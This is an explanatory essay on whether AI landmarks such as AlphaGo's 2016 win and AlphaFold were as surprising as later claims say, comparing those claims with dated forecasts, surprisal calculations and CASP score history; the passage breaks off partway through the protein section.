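# Were landmark AI achievements surprising? Later claims compared with forecasts made at the time

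## What counts as a surprise, and what counts as a record of it

When an artificial intelligence system reaches a famous goal, the people announcing it often say that it got there a decade earlier than experts expected. People have made this claim about board games, predicting the shapes of proteins and, in 2026, open problems in mathematics. They then argue that if experts' forecasts were ten years too late for one achievement, they may be too late for the next. This argument depends on what people predicted before the event, which one can often look up.

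The best-known case is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says the win came "a decade before many experts thought possible". Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* uses nearly the same words but omits "many". The wording already varied in January 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten a weaker professional, Fan Hui. Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go* (2016) quotes a researcher on what "many experts" had expected, and a few lines later the expectation is attributed to "most AI researchers".

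A claim that an AI achievement came sooner than experts "thought possible" holds up only if someone can name the experts, the date they gave their opinion and the exact event they had in mind. The words "thought possible" are also a problem, because a person who guesses that something will take ten years rarely means that it could not happen in nine.

### Surprise as a low probability

An outcome is a surprise, in the sense that one can check, if people gave it a low probability beforehand. How astonished they felt afterwards is a separate matter. The usual measure is surprisal, which Ramsay, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Manifold Perspective for Analyzing Test Data*, define as the logarithm of one over the probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit:

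surprisal = log2(1/p)

The number of bits is the number of heads in a row that would be equally unlikely with a fair coin. Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that a program will pass a law exam by next December, and one does. The surprise is log2(2), or 1 bit. If the panel had said 5%, the surprise would be log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, which is a little rarer than four heads in a row.

Because surprisal is logarithmic, the same gap in percentage points changes it more when the probabilities are small. *Multiple Confidence Intervals and Surprisal Intervals to Avoid Significance Fallacy* gives the difference between 1% and 5% as 2.3 bits, and the difference between 95% and 99% as only 0.06 bits. So it matters whether the experts gave an event a 5% or a 1% chance, and the word "unlikely" could mean either.

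Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as a date or a test score. Then one looks for the percentile at which the outcome fell, meaning the probability that the forecaster had put on a result that low or lower. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) makes this easy because it prints a whole curve. In 2019 its authors asked machine-learning researchers when human-level machine intelligence would arrive, and the combined answers came to 5% by 2030, 10% by 2034, 30% by 2047 and 50% by 2060. Arrival in 2047 would be thirteen years "early", and yet it would fall at the 30th percentile, which is hardly a surprise. Arrival in 2030 would fall at the 5th, for 4.3 bits. (One uses "by 2030" rather than "in 2030" because any single year is improbable on a curve that stretches over a century.)

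Where forecasters gave only a few points, someone has to estimate the curve between them. For example, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey report, fits a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times, to each respondent's answers and then averages the curves.

A median forecast alone doesn't show how surprising an outcome was. A forecaster's median splits the probability in half, so that you are "about equally likely to get it too early as too late", as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* puts it. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, one group's median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. The outcome was above the median, but without the spread of the forecasts we can't tell whether it fell at the 60th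 percentile or the 99th.

### From "ten years away" to a probability

Most old statements about AI include no probability. The only record may be a remark to a reporter that an achievement was "about ten years away". The simplest way to get a probability from such a remark is to assume that the stated number of years, m, is a median and that the chance of the event is the same in every year until it happens.

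Let q be the chance that a year goes by without the event. After m years the chance of still waiting is q^m. Because m is the median, q^m = 1/2, and so q = 2^(−1/m). After t years the chance of still waiting is q^t = 2^(−t/m), which leaves

P(event within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

This reads "ten years away" as a 50% chance within ten years, with the same chance each year. The chance is then 6.7% in any one year and 1 − 2^(−0.2), about 13%, within two years. If the event arrives after two years, its surprisal is 2.9 bits, about the same as three heads in a row, which is much less dramatic than "eight years early" sounds.

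Only the ratio of t to m matters, so the same figures serve for any stated wait:

| Share of the stated wait that had passed | For "ten years away" | Implied probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 years | 29% | 1.8 bits |
| One quarter | 2.5 years | 16% | 2.7 bits |
| One fifth | 2 years | 13% | 2.9 bits |
| One tenth | 1 year | 6.7% | 3.9 bits |
| One twentieth | 6 months | 3.4% | 4.9 bits |

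To get down to 5%, the event would have to come within about nine months of the remark.

The mathematics is that of radioactive decay, with m as the half-life. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applies it to how often AI agents fail on longer tasks, and points out that the median remaining wait is the same from any starting point. Someone who predicted in 2010 that an achievement was ten years away should still say "ten years" in 2015 if it hasn't happened by then. Some experts talk like that. Others believe that a definite amount of work remains, so they think the chance is low at first and rises later.

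The 2019 respondents' median forecast was 41 years away, so the formula would give about a 22% chance by 2034, but they gave 10%. An older survey has a similar gap. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports answers to a questionnaire that let people choose any year from 2012 onwards for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance, while a constant yearly chance would imply a little over 20% by 2022. For people who think this way, the formula understates how surprising an early arrival would be.

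The error can also go the other way. Suppose a forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a half-life of 3 years, or hard, with a half-life of 66. The overall median is still ten years, but the chance within two years is about 20% instead of 13%. The formula is therefore accurate to within a bit or two, which is enough only to separate a mild surprise from an extreme one.

The bigger worry is that the remark was never a median. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* collects public statements about human-level AI. An earlier coding of those statements could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" some fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same. A person who says that AI "will not be here by 2080" has given only a lower limit, and the median could be 2085 or 2300. The January 2016 sentence about Go also gives only a lower limit.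 Strictly, not expecting something in the next decade means giving it less than even odds over ten years, so under the formula 13% is the upper limit on the chance within two years, and the true figure could be far lower.

A named year may also be a mode, the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode usually comes before the median. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the group behind the scenario "AI 2027" had pushed back its forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the newspapers compared an old mode with a new median. The forecasts had moved later, but part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics.

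### Which records deserve the most trust

The best evidence is a probability that someone wrote down, with a date, under rules that let others score it. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect such probabilities from many people and score them once the outcome is known. Research tournaments do the same with chosen participants. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 169 people, including subject experts and superforecasters, whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate. When the institute first scored the forecasts, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The scores showed that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

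Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of old long-range forecasts and found that many could not be marked right or wrong. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be checked because "reliable" is too vague.

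Even careful forecasts can be hard to grade. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) grades AI predictions that he had published a year earlier with percentages attached. He had given an 80% chance that the best median score on a set of Atari video games would be between 300% and 500% of a human tester's level. A system called Ape-X reached 434%, so he marked the prediction true. But Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems, and the best result he knew of with resources comparable to theirs was 223%. He had not set a rule about computing power. He had also given a 70% chance of "impressive" progress in transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task for another), and had to ask an expert whether the year's work counted.

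Bets come next. They have written terms and the loser pays, but a bet shows only an upper or lower limit on the probability each side gave the event. Someone who bets against an event at even odds thinks it less than 50% likely, which could mean 45% or 1%. A bet also reflects the views of only two people, who may be betting partly for the publicity.

Surveys reach many more people and can ask for probabilities directly, but respondents usually gain nothing by being right. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had never checked the forecasts. It also matters which average a survey reports. Among one group in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the median of the 50% dates was 2040 and the mean was 2073, because the form accepted years up to 5000 and a few very late answers raised the mean.

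A dated quotation is weaker still. It seldom includes a probability, and somebody chose to print it. People who volunteer predictions also differ from people who answer questionnaires. AI Impacts compared the two groups' predictions of human-level AI and found that survey dates were later by roughly a decade, with a lot of scatter. Recollection after the event is the weakest record, because hindsight bias (remembering one's earlier view as closer to the outcome than it was) can distort it. Memory is a poor substitute for a written record even among professional forecasters. When the AI Futures Project traced the past views of one of its own members, it could find no numerical prediction from him for 2013 to 2017.

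### How comparisons go wrong

One name can cover several events. "AI beats humans at Go" might mean beating a European champion or beating one of the best players alive, and a prediction about the second, harder feat cannot show that the first came early. In Brundage's Atari example, the event was defined by the same number, but the comparison still depended on how much computing power one allowed.

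A subtler problem is lead time, the gap between a forecast and the event, because almost any unscheduled event looks very unlikely a week beforehand. In November 2026, after an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that "Forecasters still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the remark, in which Yudkowsky identifies neither the forecasters nor the question they answered. If 2035 was their median and the chance of a proof was constant over time, the probability of a proof in that particular week was under 0.2%, or more than nine bits of surprise. If they had instead given even odds of a proof within a year, the probability for a given week would still have been only 1.3%, or about six bits. A fair comparison of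 landmarks uses forecasts made at similar lead times, such as one year or five years.

One expert's forecast can also be mistaken for the view of a whole field. Brundage, writing in February 2016, knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts thought about the future of computer Go. One prominent Go programmer had said ten years, while another specialist in game-playing AI, whom Brundage had asked in 2015, had said five at most. A journalist who quotes only the first is reporting a real forecast, but it shows little about what experts in general expected. Larger collections of forecasts can be unrepresentative too. A 2016 review by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that about 70% of the individual AI forecasts it had collected came from three categories of people, one of them a tight-knit group of futurists.

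### Why one unlikely event does not refute a forecaster

A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance may have made no mistake if it happens, since such events happen one time in ten. One can test a forecaster's calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but this takes many forecasts. Brundage's review contains eleven that he could settle. Three of the five he had given 60% came true, as did one of the three at 70% and all three at 80% or more. A well-calibrated person would get roughly the same results, but eleven forecasts are too few to rule out moderate overconfidence.

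A single event is still some evidence about which forecaster to trust. If one forecaster gave the event a 10% chance and a rival gave it 50%, its occurrence multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by five. A reader who had trusted the first forecaster twice as much as the rival should now trust the rival two and a half times as much as the first.

Several such events count for more than one does, but less than multiplying their probabilities suggests. Say a group gave 10% to each of four AI landmarks and all four happened. If the four were independent, the probability of this was one in 10,000, or 13.3 bits, and the group's AI forecasts would deserve little confidence. But landmarks in AI share causes. A better training method or a large increase in computing power can bring several of them forward together. In the extreme case, the four always happen together or not at all, and the probability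 of all four is 10%.

How the four came to attention also matters, because people look up old forecasts when a landmark arrives but seldom when one fails to. Brundage gave a 70% chance that a program would outplay humans at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017. By his reckoning none did, and a fair test of whether forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress has to include that miss along with the landmarks that arrived early.

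## Go: forecasts from 1997 to the match of March 2016

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The weaker player often starts with extra stones on the board, and the size of this handicap measures the gap in skill. Adjacent amateur ranks, or "dan", differ by roughly one stone. Professional dan ranks are closer together.

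Computers had beaten the best chess players by searching through moves and replies and scoring the resulting positions, mostly by adding up the value of the pieces. Both parts of this method were harder to apply to Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and counting stones does not show who is winning.

### What people predicted up to 2014

The most pessimistic forecast came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, just after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. He said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and "maybe even longer". He argued that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months. A Taiwanese foundation was offering $1.4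 million for a program that could beat a human champion by 2000, and the reporter joked that programmers wanted the deadline extended by a century or two.

In 2016 the same reporter went back to Hut, who said he had been "way off". The reporter's second article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted, calls the hundred-year view "the prevailing wisdom" of 1997. The first article gives little support for that. Several Go programmers explain there why the problem is hard, but only Hut, who was not a programmer, gives a number of years.

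Ten years later Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, was far more optimistic. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) he wrote that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years". He planned to use fast search, as Deep Blue had. A program that looks 12 moves ahead, with 200 choices at each move, faces 200^12 positions, or about 4 × 10^27. Hsu thought that two known ways of skipping unpromising branches would together reduce this number to its fourth root, 200^3, or 8 million. Evaluating each of those positions might require searching up to a million more, but he expected the hardware of 2017 to search 100 trillion positions a second.

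AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight and a half years after the article, so Hsu had nearly the right date. He was wrong about the method, though. He thought Monte Carlo tree search, the technique most of the best Go programs were moving to, "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans, but it became one of AlphaGo's two main components.

Monte Carlo tree search avoids having to score a position. The program picks a move to examine, plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and records who won. It does this many thousands of times, testing moves more often if they have done well so far, and then plays a move with a good record. Rémi Coulom, a French programmer, devised the method for his program Crazy Stone.

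In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a leading Japanese professional, with a four-stone head start. A reporter for Wired then asked Coulom when a machine would win without one. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post from that May, reprints his answer. He said, "I think maybe ten years," and added, "But I do not like to make predictions." The reporter thought even ten years might be too optimistic. He also quoted the director of a documentary about Go, who considered it an open question whether computers would ever beat the best professionals.

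The comments under the blog post give a small sample of what interested readers thought that month. One predicted "never". Another thought that ten more years "should do the trick", but found it hard to predict because Go research received so little money. A third asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, the combination that DeepMind would use. (Deep neural networks are programs with many layers of adjustable connections that learn from examples; in reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error.) This reader didn't expect such a program to match the best existing ones.

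In his book *Superintelligence*, published in the middle of 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and that if this continued "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". He was extrapolating from a trend, and didn't say how likely he thought it was to continue.

The other came from three specialists in game-playing programs, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*. They reported that Go programs had improved dramatically after programmers adopted Monte Carlo methods around 2005, but more slowly in the past few years. They believed that programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters, but gave no date. The online version, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, ends with a more definite note on the authors. In it, Schaeffer found it plausible that a computer would beat the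 grandmasters soon, and added, "Ten years ago, I thought that wouldn't happen in my lifetime."

In the two years before AlphaGo, specialists' published forecasts ranged from "soon" to "maybe ten years". The Wired reporter found that programmers almost unanimously agreed computers would eventually win, and the real doubters were Go players.

### David Levy on chess and on Go

David Levy, a chess master who had spent most of his adult life in game-playing AI, expected a much longer wait. In February 2016, after AlphaGo's first victory had become public, he wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling anyone who would listen that a world-champion Go program would take "until 2035 or thereabouts". He conceded that he was wrong. He also said he had correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a Go professional by 1994.

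The 2035 forecast is hard to score because Levy did not specify when he first made it, saying only that he had repeated it since 1994. If we count from 1994, the forecast wait was 41 years, and the match with Lee came after 22. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the probability of the match coming that soon was 31%, or 1.7 bits of surprise. If he was still forecasting 2035 in March 2014, the wait was 21 years and the match came after two, which gives 6% and 4.0 bits.

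Levy had done better with chess. In 1968 he bet £500 that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years, and won. In 2016 he recalled that he had later named 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning world champion, and Deep Blue did so that year. He was referring to Levy (1986), *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*. However, a reader who summarized the same work in a newsgroup discussion that Hyatt (1993) took part in gave a different year. According to the reader, Levy had extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs between 1967 and 1985, and one of his methods projected 1994. Levy may well have printed 1997 too, as the result of another method, but then he had at least two dates to choose from when he looked back. Both dates were within three years of the event, which was about a decade away.

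Other chess forecasts predicted success too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would surpass humans at chess in ten years, but it took forty. According to *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989), Hans Berliner, a leading expert on computer chess, expected computers to outplay the world champion within four years, but it took eight.

Levy forecast progress in chess by extrapolating from nearly twenty years of ratings, but for Go he argued from the game's difficulty. He reasoned that strong players often can't explain why a move is good, so programmers could not get that knowledge from them, and without it progress had to be slow. AlphaGo's designers avoided this problem by training it on 30 million moves from expert games, which didn't require players to explain their moves.

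### From the December 2014 paper to the announcement

The first clear sign that this could work came in December 2014, nine months after Coulom's remark, when a DeepMind team released a paper on a neural network trained on records of expert games. The network predicted the expert's next move correctly 55% of the time, better than any earlier program. It could also play by choosing the move it rated most likely, which took a few milliseconds, while other programs searched for about five seconds. It did not beat the best of them. A group in Edinburgh had released similar but weaker results ten days earlier.

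The day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who had spent two semesters on Monte Carlo tree search, explained why this paper mattered. He thought the obvious next step was to use a strong move predictor to guide the search, if someone could keep the computing time manageable. He therefore found AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising". He also defended Coulom, who had spoken before the paper came out.

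Irpan wrote after the event, so hindsight bias may have coloured his view, and he cites no forecast of his own from 2015. One part of the result did surprise him. He had assumed that AlphaGo's gains came from better search, but learned that much of the improvement came from letting the network play against itself. Without any search, the improved network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%.

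In February 2015 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, gave a talk in Cambridge. Charles Matthews, a strong amateur who had taught him Go at university, was in the audience. In *Go and AI*, posted on a Go players' forum that year, Matthews reported an announcement that Go would be "a solved problem" for AI by about 2016. He added that DeepMind apparently had a machine of about his own level, three dan.

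Most replies were sceptical. One poster asked whether it could just mean that the programmers would work out the right number of compensation points for the second player. Another would have been "more than surprised" to see a program stronger than the best human in 2016, and thought that anyone who made such a statement "does not know what he is talking about". A third, who had read the December paper closely, noticed that the network misjudged which groups of stones were safe and had been tested against search programs running below full strength. He still thought it might be a significant breakthrough, though "probably not by 2016".

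Some of the disagreement was about the word "solved", which in game theory means that one can prove the best play. Matthews explained that the wording was his own and that Hassabis surely meant the level Deep Blue had reached in chess. If so, this was the most accurate forecast, made thirteen months before the match with Lee. But Matthews's account is the only source for it. Hassabis also ran the project he was describing, and knew things about its progress that no outsider did.

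From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, behind closed doors in London. It won all five formal games and three of five informal games played with less time to think. DeepMind kept the result secret for almost four months.

Hassabis did hint at it. On 21 October, twelve days after the match ended, the games writer Dario De Toffoli interviewed him and wondered aloud whether there might be a surprise about Go. Hassabis replied that "in a few months there will be quite a big surprise" (De Toffoli, 2015, *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*). The American Go E-Journal soon reported nearly the same exchange in *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015), but said it came from an interview with the Royal Society.

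By November 2015 the public knew that DeepMind was about to announce something, and specialists tried to guess how large it was. Anders Kierulf, who wrote the program SmartGo, looked at what Facebook had published. Facebook's network alone played at first-dan amateur level, and adding search had brought mixed results. In *Go at Facebook*, Kierulf (2015) guessed that Google was doing something similar and concluded that the top Go programs were safe as long as the two companies stuck to general methods. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui seven weeks earlier. Kierulf added that things would "get interesting" once companies that large set out to beat the strongest humans.

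By December 2015, Wired was describing a race between Google and Facebook, according to American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015). Coulom now expected a mixture of neural networks and tree search to solve Go. He thought Google would take a significant step, but was unlikely to have a program that could beat the top players so soon. He was right about the method, but a Google program beat a top player a few months later, in March 2016.

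The specialists had reason to be cautious, since the best public evidence came from Facebook's program. It was still only third in a competition among machines when DeepMind made its announcement (HAL 90210, 2016, *No Go*, The Guardian).

### Two matches on the forecasting platforms

On 27 January 2016, DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui and a match against Lee Sedol to be played in March. Fan was the best player in Europe, but the leading professionals in East Asia were much stronger, and Lee had been the top player of the past decade.

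*In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), which opened on Metaculus on 22 December 2015, asked about the easier of the two. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), the users' combined probability was 30% before the Fan Hui result came out and 90% afterwards. Others who later looked at the same Metaculus chart put the earlier figure nearer 20%.

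A "yes" carries 1.7 bits of surprise at 30% and 2.3 bits at 20%, the latter about the same as two heads in a row. If the chance is constant, 30% within a year implies a median wait of about two years. Someone who thought a win over a professional was ten years away would have given it a 7% chance within a year. A month before the news, Metaculus users therefore gave a win at least three times the probability implied by the claim about "a decade". Hassabis's hint may have raised their figure, and it is unclear how many of the 131 people who eventually took part had done so by January.

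When the question opened, a program had already beaten a professional, but the forecasters didn't know. That match, played in October 2015, couldn't strictly count because the question was about 2016, and Astral Codex Ten recalls a further debate over whether it had been official enough. This is why the probability stopped at 90%. The question resolved on 15 March, the day the match against Lee ended.

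Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) collected 1,224 forecasts from 571 people on the March 2016 match. People who later checked its history found that on 8 March, the day before the first game, the forecast gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning. A similar Metaculus question gave 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly steady since early February. There was later a dispute about what the superforecasters among the 571 had predicted. At 65%, AlphaGo's victory carried 0.6 bits of surprise, less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

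The final forecast of 98% on the Good Judgment Open question came after AlphaGo had won the first two games of the match. The question closed at 01:00 Greenwich time on 12 March, a few hours before the third game, and AlphaGo needed to win only one of the remaining three. If its chance of winning each game was p, its chance of losing all three was (1 − p)^3. For two equally strong players this is 12.5%, so AlphaGo would have been an 87.5% favourite by then even against an equal opponent. To reach 98%, forecasters needed only to give it about a 73% chance of winning each game.

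The crowd's 65% forecast implies that AlphaGo had about a 58% chance of winning each game of the best-of-five match, if that chance was the same in every game. The crowd thus thought the two sides were close. AlphaGo won 4–1. With a 58% chance per game, it would have won at least four of the five games about 30% of the time. The size of the victory was therefore a little more surprising than the victory itself, but the surprise was still less than two bits.

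In a statement that Google DeepMind printed in January, Lee said, "I am confident that I can win." He gave no probability, and players rarely announce before a match that they expect to lose. He and other professionals had the October games against Fan to study, but the program had changed by March. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, which end with Hassabis's name, label the program that beat Fan as version 13 and the one that played in Seoul as version 18.

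### How "maybe ten years" became "at least another 10 years"

David Silver and Hassabis wrote on Google's research blog on 27 January that experts had expected a computer to need "at least another 10 years" to beat an elite professional. Most later accounts repeat this sentence. Silver and Hassabis didn't name the experts or say when they had made the forecast. Hassabis wrote a second announcement for Google DeepMind the same day, which uses much of the same wording but doesn't include this sentence.

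In its abstract, the Nature paper (Silver, 2016) applies the ten-year forecast to a different event. It describes beating a human professional in the full-sized game as "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away". AlphaGo had done that, but it had not yet beaten one of the world's elite players, unless Fan counts as one, as he does in the blog post.

Coulom's remark is the most likely origin, though Silver and Hassabis didn't name him. Reports had been dropping its qualifications since 2014. The Escapist reported "I think maybe ten years" as a belief that it would take another decade, but did mention his reluctance to make predictions. Big Think summarised the same Wired article as "Experts predict that computer dominance in Go remains at least 10 years out", although the forecast came from one expert. The "at least" may come from the reporter's own doubt that ten years would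 be enough. In December 2015, Wired itself wrote without qualification that Coulom had "predicted" another ten years.

After the announcement, MIT Technology Review ran a headline that Google had mastered Go "a Decade Earlier Than Expected", as Irpan noted, and Wired cited Coulom again. The headline would be right only if experts in January 2016 had still expected a ten-year wait. Coulom made his ten-year estimate in March 2014, which put the date at 2024. That was before the December 2014 paper, which gave him and everyone else a reason to shorten the estimate.

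Even taken at face value, his remark doesn't make AlphaGo a very improbable event. Two years passed between the remark and the match with Lee, a fifth of the stated wait, and converting the wait into a probability gives 13%, or 2.9 bits. If one thinks that the win over Fan already met his description, the gap was about nineteen months, for 10% and 3.3 bits. The same conversion for the other dated forecasts, up to the match with Lee, gives this:

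| Forecast | Stated wait | Time that passed | Implied probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, July 1997 | 100 years | 18.6 years | 12% | 3.0 bits |
| Hsu, October 2007 | within 10 years | 8.4 years | at least 44% | at most 1.2 bits |
| Coulom, March 2014 | "maybe ten years" | 2 years | 13% | 2.9 bits |
| Bostrom, mid-2014 | "about a decade" | 1.7 years | 11% | 3.2 bits |

Hut's forecast of a hundred years missed by about eighty years and Coulom's forecast of ten missed by about eight, but the two are almost equal in proportion, since about a fifth of the predicted wait had passed in each case. The 12% chance attributed to Hut for the first nineteen years is probably too high, because someone who says "a hundred years, maybe even longer" would hardly give that period so much. The same objection applies to Coulom, but with less force, because he was hesitant about his number.

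### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

The table covers what people said, but handicap games also allow a rough check of whether AlphaGo was stronger than one would have expected from the measured progress of Go programs. In March 2013, and again in March 2014, Crazy Stone beat a Japanese professional with a four-stone head start. At the second event, a rival program, Zen, lost to Yoda with the same head start. The programs were therefore around four stones weaker than the professionals.

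Katja Grace's 2013 study of progress in algorithms had found that Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades, close to Bostrom's one dan a year. At that rate, the programs of 2014 would have caught up around 2018. Bostrom's forecast of a decade implies a gap of about ten levels, more than twice what the handicap games suggest. AlphaGo was two years early by the estimate based on those games, but that estimate depends on a handful of games and on a rate that may not have held. The handicap was the same in 2014 as in 2013, and Schaeffer and his co-authors also saw a slowdown. A forecaster who gave more weight to the latest years would have chosen a date later than 2018.

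AlphaGo did jump well above the trend of one stone a year, which would have brought a gain of a stone and a half between March 2014 and October 2015. Silver and Hassabis reported that AlphaGo beat the leading Go programs even after giving them four stones. A single-machine version won 499 of 500 even games against them. On the Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, that record corresponds to a gap of about 1,080 points (400 × log10 499). One loss is too few to measure the gap well, and some of the opponents were weaker than others, but no plausible correction would reduce the gain to an ordinary year's progress.

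Part of the jump came from hardware. The version that beat Fan ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, by Irpan's account, and training took about a month on 50 graphics chips. Crazy Stone and Zen competed on commercially available machines with 64 processor cores. Grace had attributed about half of the earlier progress in Go to faster hardware, so such a sudden increase should have produced some jump by itself. But hardware can't explain the whole jump, because the single-machine version had only 48 processors and 8 graphics chips and still won nearly every game. Go programmers had also told Wired in 2014 that their programs gained little from extra processing power and depended mainly on the quality of the code.

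The change in effort is harder to measure, but it was large. In February 2016, Miles Brundage was already asking how much of AlphaGo's lead was due to hardware and effort before it could be called a break in the trend. Coulom had written Crazy Stone mostly by himself, and he stopped working on it for nearly two years after 2008 because the public and his university showed little interest. Fifteen members of the AlphaGo team came on stage at the closing ceremony in Seoul, and others had worked on it too. The old rate of one stone a year came from the work of hobbyists, academics and a few small businesses. Extending that rate to 2018 or 2024 meant assuming that nobody would put much more money into Go, but after the December 2014 paper anyone following the field could see that Google was doing so.

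## Protein structure prediction: what was expected after the 2018 contest

Demis Hassabis had long described DeepMind's successes in Go and other games as steps towards AI that helps people understand the world, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020). On 30 November 2020 the company announced that its program AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. In DeepMind's announcement (2020), the structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said this had happened "decades before many people in the field would have predicted".

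Ramakrishnan didn't say who these people were. But protein researchers have tested their programs against each other every two years since 1994, which provides a long series of scores to compare the result with. One researcher also published a forecast in 2018.

### The contest and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the sequence cheaply, but finding the shape of a single protein can take years. Since the sequence determines the shape, scientists spent half a century trying to calculate the shape from the sequence.

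In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of these groups may have "predicted" structures they already knew. To rule this out, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, or have solved but not released, and send the teams only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Assessors then compare these with the laboratory structures without knowing which team sent which prediction.

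The easier targets have relatives whose structures are already known, and a program can start from those structures. The hardest, which CASP calls "free modelling" targets, have no detectable relative of known structure.

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. One lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its proper place. The score is

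GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

where P1 is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right position, P2 the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If a prediction puts 60% of them within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores about 84. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of 20 is little better than random, at 50 the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details start to be right as well.

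A score of 100 is almost impossible because the laboratory structures also contain errors. For example, neighbouring molecules in a crystal can push part of a protein out of its natural shape. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, estimated the practical limit from the easiest targets of earlier contests, where the best predictions levelled off at about 90. This is why people treat 90 as comparable to experiment. The figure is only approximate, because the best predictions for the easiest targets averaged about 95 in 2020, so part of the earlier limit must have come from the programs, not the laboratory structures. Lupas and colleagues set the bar for matching experiment at 95.

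### The scores from 1994 to 2020

In the first contest, the best median score over all targets was 47. It rose to about 60 by 2002 and then stagnated, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. Predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random in 1994. After some progress in the second contest, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed".

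The stagnation ended when programs began using evolutionary evidence. Related proteins in different species have slightly different sequences. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, and enough of these contacts determine its shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that from 2000 to 2014 only about 20% of the most confident contact predictions were right. The figure rose to just under 50% in 2016 and about 70% in 2018, when the leading groups used deep learning.

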